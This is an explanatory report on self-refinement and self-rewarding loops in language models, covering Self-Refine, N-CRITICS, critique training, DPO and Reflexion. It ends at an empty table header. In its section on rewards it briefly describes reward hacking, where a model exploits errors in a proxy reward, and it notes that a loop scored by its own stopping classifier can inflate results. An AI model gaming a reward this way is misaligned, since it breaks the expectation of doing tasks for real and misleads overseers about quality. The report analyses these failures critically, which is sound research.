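# Self-refinement and self-rewarding loops in language models: gains, drift and the stability-plasticity trade-off

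## How a language model can revise its answers or its own weights

In self-refinement, a large language model criticises and rewrites its own answer, but its weights don't change. In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own answers, and a training procedure uses those scores to update its weights. Self-Refine popularised self-refinement in 2023. Reflexion, published the same year, added a memory that carries lessons from one attempt to the next. Self-Rewarding Language Models used the model's own scores to train it in 2024. The literature has since grown rapidly. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them dated from 2026, although their search favoured recent work.

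A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. From the user's text, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed while the model answers a question. Fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which makes answers like those examples more probable.

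### Produce, judge, change, repeat

Almost every method in this field repeats the same steps. The model produces one or more answers, a judge scores or criticises them, the answers or the model's weights are revised in response, and the next round starts from the result. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes most earlier self-improvement algorithms as a loop of this kind, in which the model generates several responses, verifies them itself and is then trained on the better ones. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider frame of self-evaluation followed by self-update, in which the update can change either the response or the model.

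Most of these systems are less isolated than the word "self" suggests. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, though it may still use teacher models, verifiers or separate reward models. Much depends on the information available for judging an answer. In intrinsic self-correction, the model rewrites its answer with no outside information about whether the answer is right. A loop has external feedback when it can use a test result, a checklist, a reference answer or another model's critique.

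Self-refinement can replace one error with another that is harder to notice. For example, a user might want a function that averages the readings from a temperature sensor and reports when there are none. The model's first draft divides the sum of the readings by their number, so an empty list makes it divide by zero and crash. When a second prompt asks it to criticize the draft, the model finds the crash and rewrites the function to return 0 for an empty list. The program no longer crashes, but when there are no readings it now shows a temperature of zero degrees instead of reporting that they are missing.

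### Where the loop keeps a change

How long the new error lasts depends on where the loop stores the change. If the loop revises only the answer, the error stays in that one program. The program may do harm wherever the user runs it, but the next conversation starts from the original model, which the revision did not change.

A loop can also store changes in the harness, which is everything around a fixed model that shapes its behaviour: standing instructions in the prompt, stored memories, files that describe skills, and the code that decides when to call the model and its tools. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) use the term "harness self-evolution" only when accepted revisions persist and later runs load them, which excludes adding entries to a log under fixed rules. For example, a system might store the lesson "return 0 when the list is empty". If someone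 later asks for a function that averages the prices of all current offers for a product, the stored lesson could lead the model to write one that gives a product with no offers a price of zero. Wei and colleagues warn that temporary workarounds can become standing rules this way, and that local ones can spread through shared skill libraries to teams with different data or permissions.

If the same error is in the weights, nobody can remove it by deleting a line. Fine-tuning on the revised program makes the model more likely to write similar programs, so the zero may appear in answers to prompts that don't mention sensors or averages. Every copy of the new model has this tendency, and any further training of that model starts with it.

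Chen, Wang and Qu likewise order self-improvement by persistence, with refined outputs that vanish at the end of the episode and harness changes that accumulate indefinitely. They add that an operator who has kept the old weights can roll back a bad update, whereas a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads. The harness is much easier to read and edit than the weights, but somebody has to find everything the bad entry affected. According to Wei and colleagues, recovery must cover derived skills, memories and caches as well as the tracked code, and restoring the software does not undo a data exposure. The ordering from answer to harness to weights therefore describes how long a mistake lasts if nobody notices it. It does not rank mistakes by how hard they are to remove, and those in the weights are not necessarily the hardest.

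### Rewards and the price of moving

To change the weights, a training procedure needs the judgement in a form it can calculate with. A reward is a number that measures how good an answer is: 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails, or a mark from one to ten. In these loops it is usually a proxy reward, which stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. The standard training objective balances this reward against a charge for changing the model:

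maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y an answer and r(x, y) the reward. The policy π is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy used for comparison. E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from π, so the first term rises when the model gives high-reward answers more often. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when π often gives answers that are unlikely under π_ref. The coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

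Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety, since the model could otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that maximising reward without restraint can lead to a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward. In this outcome, called reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while true quality stays flat or falls.

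The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In a simplified version of the sensor example, only two programs are possible. The reference model writes the correct one 20% of the time and one that returns zero 80% of the time, and a sound judge gives them rewards of 1 and 0. The correct program's share rises to 40% with β = 1 and to 93% with β = 0.25. A larger β therefore means a smaller step away from the reference model. This report uses β in that sense from here on, as does Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some papers use the inverse. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), β = 0 leaves the reference model unchanged, and an infinite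 β gives plain reward maximisation. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) writes η for 1/β, so a smaller η keeps the model closer to the reference. Anyone comparing settings across papers has to check first which convention each paper uses.

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. In practice, an answer that is never sampled is also unlikely to gain much probability, because the judge never scores it. This kind of training therefore mostly shifts probability among answers that the model could already write.

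The other concerns the choice of reference model. Rafailov and colleagues normally use the model from before preference training. In Song and colleagues' formulation of repeated self-improvement, the reference is the model from the previous round, so the penalty for moving away from the reference restarts from zero each round. A large β then limits the change in each round but not the total change. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches the exact solution, T rounds at β give the same policy as a single round at β/T. For example, four rounds at β = 1 bring the probability of the correct sensor program to 93%, the same as one round at β = 0.25.

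### Learning from preference pairs

Often the judge compares answers instead of scoring them. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The older method first fits a separate reward model to many such pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to optimise the policy against that reward model, sampling new answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

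The best policy is the reference model tilted towards high rewards, so DPO rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the two models. An answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO also assumes a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, which leaves a loss that can be computed from the probabilities of the two answers under the two models. Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

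Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO with human preferences in mind. In a self-rewarding loop, the model labels which of its own answers is preferred, but the calculation is the same. If the model rates the sensor program that returns zero above the correct one, DPO will make that program more likely relative to the correct one, as it would if a human had made the same choice.

The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, which may matter over many rounds. As Lambert explains, both answers can lose probability, with the rejected one losing more, and the freed probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the training data. How much this matters in practice is not well known.

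### Why a model might judge better than it writes

A model can usefully mark its own work because recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual, computational and aesthetic versions of this gap. For facts, "Is Paris the capital of France?" needs only a yes or a no, while "What is the capital of France?" needs a choice from the whole vocabulary, and a longer answer brings a chance of error at every token. For computation, checking a proposed solution can take far less work than finding one. For matters of taste, people can recognise that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it. The aesthetic gap is the hardest to rely on, since the model's judgements can't be checked against an objective measure.

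*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as positive when a model is right more often by selecting one answer from several than by producing a single answer. Song and colleagues define the gap more generally, as the change in the average quality of the model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by the judge's scores. Suppose the model writes ten sensor programs, two of them correct. If the judge keeps four, including both correct ones, the share of correct programs rises from 20% to 50%, a gap of 30 points. If it keeps four faulty ones instead, the share falls to 0% and the gap is minus 20 points.

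Song and colleagues give three conditions for a round of training to help. The answers must differ in quality so that there is something to select, and the judge must be informative about that quality. The update must also reproduce the selected answers faithfully, because the guaranteed improvement is only the gap in quality between the selected and original answers, minus whatever the update loses.

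A judge can have high raw accuracy without being informative. If 90% of the candidate answers are right, a judge that approves every answer is correct 90% of the time but does nothing to improve them. Davidson and colleagues therefore measure a judge's skill by subtracting the score of this trivial strategy from the judge's own score.

### When the judge shares the writer's errors

Song and colleagues also state that the gap is certain to be positive if, for every prompt, the judge's weighting correlates positively with true quality among the answers the model actually writes. A judge can do well on answers from other sources and still fail this condition on its own answers. If the model returned zero because it confused "no readings" with "a reading of zero", it will probably approve the zero for the same reason. Having the model write tests doesn't solve this, since a test that expects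 zero will pass. Chen, Wang and Qu call this a self-confirming loop, in which the writer and the judge have correlated biases because they share weights.

The KL penalty gives little protection against a shared misunderstanding, because the reference model already favours the mistaken answers. The penalty guards against the judge's errors on answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the judge in the two-program example rewards the wrong program, that program's probability rises from 80% to 92% at β = 1, with a divergence of about 0.05. When the sound judge rewarded the right program, its probability rose from 20% to 40%, with a divergence of about 0.11. So in this example the penalty is larger for correcting the habit than for reinforcing it.

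Outside information can break the agreement between writer and judge. The program would fail a test written by the user, regardless of how the model judged it. Chen, Wang and Qu rank signals by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top, then the results of running code, then learned judges, and the model's own confidence at the bottom. They present the link between this ranking and the strength of demonstrated self-improvement as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

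Drift is a change that accumulates over repeated rounds in a direction nobody chose. Plasticity is how much a system gains on the task it is currently learning, and stability is how well it keeps its performance on other tasks while it learns. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures plasticity and stability for a harness that is trained on several groups of tasks in turn. Plasticity is measured as the gain in accuracy over the starting harness at the end of a group's own block of training. The stability score is reduced by interference, a drop on tasks whose turn has not yet come, and by forgetting, a drop on tasks already learned. The stored lesson about empty lists could add to plasticity in a project where an empty list should give 0, and reduce stability when it is also applied to the price calculator.

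## Revising an answer from critiques: Self-Refine and N-CRITICS

The sensor program in the previous section went through one criticism and one rewrite. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) repeats those two steps without any training or a second model. The same model criticises and rewrites its draft until the critique lists no more problems or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. N-CRITICS, from the same year, adds more critics to the loop. Later work has tested which step produces the gain and whether the gain justifies the extra computation.

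### The algorithm, line by line

Self-Refine uses three prompts, for drafting, criticising and rewriting, and each starts with a few worked examples. The drafting prompt pairs tasks with answers, the critique prompt adds feedback on each answer, and the rewriting prompt adds an improved answer. The model writes its own feedback, but it is guided by these examples, many of which Madaan and colleagues wrote themselves. They wanted feedback that is actionable, meaning that it proposes a change, and specific, meaning that it points to the words or lines that need changing.

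Write x for the task, M for the model, y_t for the draft after t rewrites and f_t for the critique of that draft. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. y₀ = M(drafting prompt, x).
2. f_t = M(critique prompt, x, y_t).
3. If f_t meets the stopping condition, or t has reached its limit, return y_t.
4. Otherwise y_{t+1} = M(rewriting prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, y_t, f_t), and go back to line 2.

The rewriting call in line 4 receives every earlier draft and critique, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The critique call in line 2 receives only the task and the current draft, so the third critique can recommend restoring something that the model removed in response to the first.

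The stopping condition in line 3 depends on the task and can be a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the critique, such as a score or a statement that the answer is correct. Madaan and colleagues generally allowed at most four rounds, though they used three for dialogue and five for making code readable.

Returning the last draft works badly when an answer must balance competing qualities. In one example, the model had to invent an acronym, and the critic gave its four versions total scores of 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25 because the scores for pronunciation and spelling rose and fell. For such tasks, the loop returns the version with the highest score. In the dialogue experiments, the loop excluded the first draft from this selection, so it could never return the original reply, even if that was the best one.

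One of the paper's examples starts with a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The draft adds each number to a running total, which takes about a million additions when n is a million. The critique calls this slow and brute-force, and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2. The rewritten function returns the formula's value in a single line. For n = 100, the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101 (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on), so both versions return 5,050.

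However, the two functions don't always agree. For n = −4, the original loop never runs and the function returns 0, while the formula returns 6. This hardly matters here, since the task was to add numbers from 1 upwards. But the critique mentions only speed, and a critic that checks only one quality does nothing to stop the model from making the others worse.

### What the seven tasks measured

Madaan and colleagues ran three OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on seven tasks with and without the loop. On average the loop added about 20 percentage points. The results for GPT-4 were:

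| Task | What the percentage counts | Draft only | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | comparisons won, according to a model judge | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Dialogue reply | comparisons won, according to a model judge | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Acronym generation | comparisons won, according to a model judge | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code readability | variables with suitable names, according to GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
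| Code optimisation | programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Constrained generation | coverage of 20 to 30 required concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Mathematics | problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The first three rows are preferences, and the last three are scores on the task itself. The two figures in the dialogue row add up to 100 because they come from a single comparison, in which the judge preferred the refined reply about three times in four. That judge was GPT-4 according to the main text, but the older text-davinci-003 according to an appendix. People also preferred the refined replies overall, though with many more ties than the model judge. Of 100 pairs of GPT-4 replies, they preferred the refined one in 54 cases and the draft in 16, and called 30 a tie. According to the appendix on human evaluation, the authors did the judging themselves, without knowing which method had produced which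 text.

In sentiment reversal, the model turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, or the reverse. The two methods scored about the same on an ordinary sentiment classifier. GPT-3.5 reached a negative target 92% of the time with plain drafts and 93.6% with refinement, and it always reached a positive one. The large gap in preference must therefore come mostly from how strongly the reviews express the sentiment. In the paper's example, food that was "disappointing" becomes "utterly terrible". A user who asked for a vivid review might welcome that change, but the plain draft was usually enough for a user who only wanted the opposite opinion.

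The gains on task scores vary widely. Constrained generation requires sentences that use a long list of concepts, so a critic can check the list and name whatever is missing. Mathematics gained 0.2 points, or about three more problems out of 1,319, because the critic usually approved wrong solutions as well as right ones. By the paper's confidence intervals, GPT-4's gains were statistically significant on every task except mathematics. ChatGPT's were significant on four of the seven tasks and GPT-3.5's on three.

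Most of the benefit comes early. Averaged over the three models, the code optimisation score went from 22.0 for the first draft to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 over three rounds, so the first rewrite brought nearly three quarters of the gain. Constrained generation went from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. Sentiment reversal rose more evenly, from 33.9 to 34.9, 36.1 and 36.8, but that series is hard to interpret because first drafts average only 8.0 on this task in the main results, so the two analyses can't have scored them the same way.

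Madaan and colleagues read 35 unsuccessful cases from mathematics and code optimisation to see why the loop fails. When critiquing its answer, the model put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. It mishandled good advice in only 6%. If the critic is the weak part, an obvious remedy is to use more critics.

### Asking several critics

*N-CRITICS* (Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) uses open models to revise answers from critiques. A primary model writes a draft, which it and several other models then criticise. All the critiques go into the prompt for the next version. In the published examples, they are simply concatenated, without voting or weighting, and the primary model has to make sense of them together. The loop runs for up to four rounds and ends earlier if the critiques indicate that the answer is satisfactory.

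In one N-CRITICS example, the question is what Eva Herzigová advertised with the slogan "Hello boys". The writer first answers "Eva Herzigová". One critic replies that the answer should be a product, another says it is Wonderbra, and the writer changes its answer to Wonderbra. Because the second critic answered the question itself, N-CRITICS combines advice on a draft with a second opinion on the facts. Its gains on factual questions may owe as much to the second opinion as to the advice.

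Mousavi and colleagues tested N-CRITICS on 400 questions from each of three datasets. Llama-70b wrote the answers, and WizardLM-70b and Llama-70b itself critiqued them. The share of exact matches, meaning answers with the same characters as a reference answer, rose from 73.15% to 78.02% on TriviaQA, from 48.79% to 50.93% on AmbigNQ and from 41.75% to 43.13% on HotpotQA.

These samples are small. The gain is about 19 questions on TriviaQA, about nine on AmbigNQ and five or six on HotpotQA. The paper gives no confidence intervals. If one answer in ten changed between right and wrong during refinement, the 95% margin on the difference would be about three percentage points either way. The TriviaQA gain would exceed that margin, but the other two could be due to chance.

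The experiment used two models with 70 billion parameters as critics for this task because critiques from the smaller Koala-13b and Vicuna-13b either failed to improve the answers or made them worse.

Large critics, on the other hand, may share the writer's mistakes. In the question-answering test, one critic was the writer itself and the other was a variant of it with further training. Suppose two critics each miss a given kind of error 30% of the time. The error gets past both 9% of the time if they miss it independently, but 30% of the time if they miss it for the same reason, such as the same false statement in their training data. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that common biases could affect the results, but they didn't measure how often their critics were wrong together.

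### Baselines from another paper

Mousavi and colleagues also report that N-CRITICS does better than earlier methods. They copied the results for comparison from *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), whose method has a model check its drafts with outside tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The comparison is weak because those results come from other base models. Llama-70b scored 41.75% on HotpotQA before any critique, already above the 38.7% listed for CRITIC.

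Some of the copied rows are also mislabeled. The AmbigNQ and HotpotQA figures listed under ChatGPT are the ones Gou and colleagues obtained with text-davinci-003. With ChatGPT, CRITIC reached 62.0% on AmbigNQ, well above the 50.93% for N-CRITICS. The paper's own table also contradicts the claim that N-CRITICS leads on all three datasets in F1, a score that gives credit for partial overlap with the reference answer. On AmbigNQ, it lists an F1 of 62.54 for N-CRITICS and 64.9 for CRITIC.

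The toxicity results have a similar problem. Mousavi and colleagues gave WizardLM-13b 1,700 non-toxic prompts from a dataset built to provoke toxic continuations. Mean toxicity fell from 0.213 to 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared this with 0.173 for CRITIC with ChatGPT, but the two numbers measure different things, because Gou and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each prompt and reported the maximum toxicity among them, which is never lower than the mean. The fall from 0.213 to 0.068 doesn't depend on the copied figures, since both numbers come from the same experiment.

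### A loop that stops on its own score

That fall has its own weakness, because the same Perspective API score was very probably used for the feedback, the decision to stop and the final result. Mousavi and colleagues do not say this outright, but Perspective, an online service, is the only dedicated toxicity classifier they name. Their loop stopped as soon as a continuation's toxicity dropped below 10%. CRITIC applies the same threshold to Perspective scores, and the percentages in the N-CRITICS example of feedback have the form in which CRITIC passes those scores to the model.

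This loop lowers its reported score even if the critiques are worthless. Suppose six continuations in ten score 0.04 and the other four score 0.47, for an average of about 0.21. A program that discarded every continuation above 0.10 and drew a new one, up to four times and without any critique, would lower the average to about 0.04. This assumes independent draws, but a prompt that has produced one toxic reply is likely to produce another, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, some of the drop from 0.213 to 0.068 must come from repeated attempts and a favourable stopping point. Any text that Perspective wrongly rates as harmless also passes both the stopping test and the final evaluation.

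There is some evidence that the critiques helped too. Toxicity fell as the number of critics grew, which redrawing alone would not explain. Mousavi and colleagues write that the improvement levels off beyond four critics, perhaps because the writing model has reached the limit of its ability, but their plot covers only zero to four critics.

CRITIC offers a useful check because Gou and colleagues also ran its loop without the Perspective classifier. With Perspective scores in the critique, ChatGPT's maximum toxicity fell from 0.325 to 0.173. When ChatGPT rated the toxicity of its own text instead, the figure was 0.339, slightly worse than with no refinement. The same happened with text-davinci-003. The loop therefore needed the classifier in that experiment, whether for its advice or for the decision to stop. To tell whether the texts really became less toxic or only scored better on Perspective,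 someone would have to score the final versions with a classifier that the loop had never used.

### What the critique adds to a second attempt

Refinement gives the model a second attempt as well as a critique, and the second attempt alone might explain any improvement. Madaan and colleagues tested this by weakening the feedback. In the table below, "generic" feedback is advice such as "improve the efficiency of the code", without saying where or how.

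| Task and model | First draft | Rewritten without feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation, ChatGPT | 23.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 41.6 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 11.4 | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |

More specific feedback gives a higher score in every row. On acronyms, however, rewriting without any feedback accounts for 6.4 of the 14.8 points gained. For code and acronyms, the full gain over the first draft is within the paper's margins of error, so the smaller differences between columns are weak evidence. The sentiment result is much clearer but strange, because rewriting without feedback scored lower than the first draft.

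Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, examined the question with newer models and a cleaner design. They used separate models as the writer, the critic and the refiner, which rewrites the draft. They tested six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 32 billion (32B) parameters, varying the size of one model while keeping the other two at 32B, and ran the loop for one round. They also ran a version with no critic, in which the refiner received only the draft. The middle columns below give the difference between the best and worst model size at each step. The last column gives the average gain, over two sets of runs, from using the smallest critic instead of none. All figures are in the units of each task.

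| Task | Writer | Critic | Refiner | Gain from a 0.6B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 and 10.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 and 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 8.0 and 7.9 |
| Code optimisation | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 and 11.1 |
| Filling in a story | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 and 4.0 |

Having a critic mattered on all five tasks, but its size mattered much less than the writer's or the refiner's. With Google's Gemma 3 models, the critic's size also mattered least, although the writer's size mattered more than the refiner's on three of the tasks.

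Yang and colleagues read samples of critiques from the smallest and largest critics to find out why. On the logic puzzles, they judged 70% of the large model's critiques to be free of misleading advice, against 64% of the small model's. The main difference was that the large critic found more errors. In one meeting plan, both critics flagged a 60-minute meeting that should have lasted 75 minutes, but only the large one flagged another meeting that fell partly outside the person's free hours. The refiner did not always use these extra findings.

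This seems to contradict N-CRITICS, where critics with 13 billion parameters were useless or harmful. One likely reason is the type of task. A critic can check a meeting plan against the given constraints and a summary against the article, but checking a trivia answer requires a fact that a small model often lacks. This explanation remains a guess, because the small critics of 2023 were also older models and the two studies differ in many other ways.

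The last column of the table also needs careful reading, because it compares critique-guided rewrites with unguided ones, which can be worse than the first draft. Even with the largest critic, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size scored below the first draft. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B refiner made an answer worse. In 41, the critique was not misleading, but the refiner changed parts of the answer that were already correct. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B refiner ignored when given the same critique.

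Madaan and colleagues had blamed almost all failures on the critique. Both findings can be true if a strong model follows advice faithfully and fails only when the advice is bad, while a weak model also fails to carry out good advice. A strong refiner can't fully make up for a weak draft. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT critique and rewrite Vicuna-13B's maths solutions, the share of correct answers rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. ChatGPT would have done far better without the draft, since it solved 74.8% of the same kind of problem by itself.

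Untrained critics helped less in a larger comparison. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had five models from the LLaMA family answer questions in five areas, from dialogue to code, and then revise the answers with or without a critique. With GPT-4 as the judge and ties counted as half a win, revisions made without a critique had a 72.6% win rate against the original answers. With critiques from five untrained critics, the win rate ranged from 63.6% to 75.8%, and three of the five did worse than no critique. When GPT-4 instead scored each answer from 1 to 10, four of the five critics led to slightly higher scores than no critique. Whether a critique improves on a plain second attempt seems to depend on the task, the critic and the measure.

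### Training critics on what their advice achieves

Training can make a critic much more accurate without making it more useful. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, first fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, after discarding those with a wrong verdict. On problems from the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. The share of problems solved after refinement rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%, and the model solved 14.4% without any critique. The fine-tuned critics often reached the right verdict through shallow reasoning. They located errors but gave vague advice on how to fix them, or merely restated the problem.

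Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a reward in two parts:

reward = R_judge + λ · R_refine

R_judge is 1 if the critic's verdict on a solution is right and 0 otherwise. R_refine applies only when the solution is wrong and the critic judges it wrong. The writer then produces eight new solutions from the critique, and R_refine is the share that are correct. If three of the eight are correct and λ = 1, the critic's reward is 1 + 3/8. Because generating the new solutions takes a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with λ = 0, which rewards only the verdict, and then for 300 steps with λ = 1.

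With the finished critic, the same writer solved 21.2% of the AIME problems after one round of refinement. Only part of the gain came from the reward for useful advice. The writer's score was already 18.5% with the critic trained for the first 600 steps, and it rose to 19.6% when Tang and colleagues kept rewarding verdicts alone for the remaining steps. Rewarding useful advice therefore added 1.6 points on this test, and 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other sets of competition problems. With a stronger writer, a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the second stage raised the score by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but lowered it by 0.7 points on AIME 2024.

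Yu and colleagues dropped the verdict. They rewarded the critic by the share of rewrites that a judge model preferred to the original answer, estimated from five rewrites per critique, with a KL penalty like the one in the standard objective. This reward can be used for tasks such as dialogue, where no correct answer exists. Training raised the success rate of their best small critic, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, from 75.8% to 84.3%, while rewriting without a critique reached 72.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers can be checked more objectively, the writers solved 42.1% at first, 54.4% after an unguided rewrite, 58.1% with the untrained critic and 71.0% with the trained one. Three of the five writers were older LLaMA-2 models, so the critic's advice may again have contained part of the solution.

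Yu and colleagues also trained critics directly on which of two critiques a judge model preferred. This clearly helped two of the five critics and made the LLaMA-3 critic slightly worse. Human readers found that critic's critiques nearly as good as those of the critic that had learned from rewrites, whose win rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The gap was 20.5 points for the resulting rewrites. A critique that reads well may therefore be of little help to the model using it to revise an answer.

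Both methods train the critic with outside information. RefCritic uses correct answers, and most of Yu and colleagues' experiments use another model's preferences. Once trained, the critic no longer needs this information, but neither result shows that a model can teach itself to criticise without outside help during training.

### The cost of critique rounds

Self-Refine calls the model once for the draft and twice for each rewrite, so four rewrites take nine calls. In N-CRITICS, each critic adds a call to every round, so four critics and four rounds can take 21 calls. Either method takes fewer calls if it stops early.

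The number of calls understates the computation needed, because the prompts get longer. In Self-Refine, the prompt for the fourth rewrite contains four drafts and four critiques. If every draft and critique has the same length, the model writes nine of them over the full run and reads 24, not counting the task and the worked examples. Reinforcement learning also made the critiques in RefCritic longer, with the average growing from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for one model and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the other.

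The same computation could instead produce several independent answers. For questions with a short answer, a program can then choose the most frequent one, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared majority voting with Self-Refine at equal token use, testing Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, the largest model solved 88.7% of the problems with a single solution, using 291 tokens, and the same share with three rounds of Self-Refine, using 1,374. Majority voting with as many tokens as Self-Refine solved 92.3%. On harder competition problems, a single solution and Self-Refine both reached 66.7%, and voting reached 73.0%.

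Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below voting in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Three of these differences remained significant after Mirzaei corrected for the number of comparisons. Self-Refine scored the same as a single solution in five of the six combinations and lower in the sixth. The comparison somewhat favors Self-Refine because it counts only the tokens a model writes, not those it has to reread. However, it provides little evidence about larger models, and mathematics is the task on which Self-Refine had gained least from the start.

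A trained critic does better against voting, at least with a weak writer. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-14B solved 21.2% of the problems with one round of RefCritic, 19.2% with a vote among eight solutions, and 23.3% with a vote among 64. With the stronger, R1-distilled writer, refinement reached 56.3% and a vote among eight solutions reached 61.6%. Tang and colleagues did not equalize the number of tokens the two methods used, so these figures give only a rough idea of how the methods compare in accuracy per token.

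Voting works only when separate answers can match, so it can't be used for dialogue replies or essays. The closest test for such tasks also comes from Madaan and colleagues, who had ChatGPT write four separate drafts without feedback. Human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. But a refined output could take up to nine calls in their set-up, so the test doesn't show how refinement would compare with nine separate drafts.

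## Carrying lessons from one attempt to the next: Reflexion

Self-Refine discards its critiques once the answer is finished. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write a short lesson after each failed attempt at a task and read it before trying again. They worked largely with agents, language models that act in an environment by issuing commands and reading the results. The model's weights stay fixed, as in Self-Refine. The method's success depended heavily on how the agent found out that it had failed.

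### Actor, evaluator, lesson, memory

An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the record of its actions and their results. After a failure, a reflection step turns that record into a lesson in plain language. A memory keeps the latest lessons, usually one to three, so that the prompt doesn't grow too long. If m is the memory, which starts empty, the loop runs as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task with m in its prompt, which produces a record τ_t.
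2. The evaluator computes a score r_t from τ_t. If the score counts as success, or no trials remain, the loop stops.
3. The reflection step writes a lesson s_t from τ_t, r_t and m.
4. The memory adds s_t and drops its oldest lesson if it is full. The task resets, and the loop returns to line 1.

The score is often a single bit, success or failure, for an attempt of perhaps thirty actions. When an attempt fails, the model has to guess which action caused the failure. A correct guess gives it much more to work with on the next attempt than the score alone, but if the guess is wrong, it starts that attempt with a false explanation of the failure.

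### A mug and a desk lamp

One of the paper's examples comes from AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first attempt, it searches the drawers, finds a mug next to a lamp on desk 1, and picks up the mug. It then goes to look for a lamp at desk 2, which has none, and twice tries to switch one on there. The attempt fails.

In its lesson, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp is on desk 1 and plans to start there. On the second attempt, it takes three actions: go to desk 1, take the mug, turn on the lamp.

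The useful part of this lesson is the lamp's location. The order of the search was not really the problem, since in the first attempt the agent was already holding the mug beside a working lamp. The mistaken diagnosis did no harm because the simulation reset the same room with the lamp in the same place. In a different room, the location would be useless, and the agent would be left with only the doubtful rule about search order.

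### Where the success signals came from

| Experiment | Source of the success signal | Without lessons (%) | With lessons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
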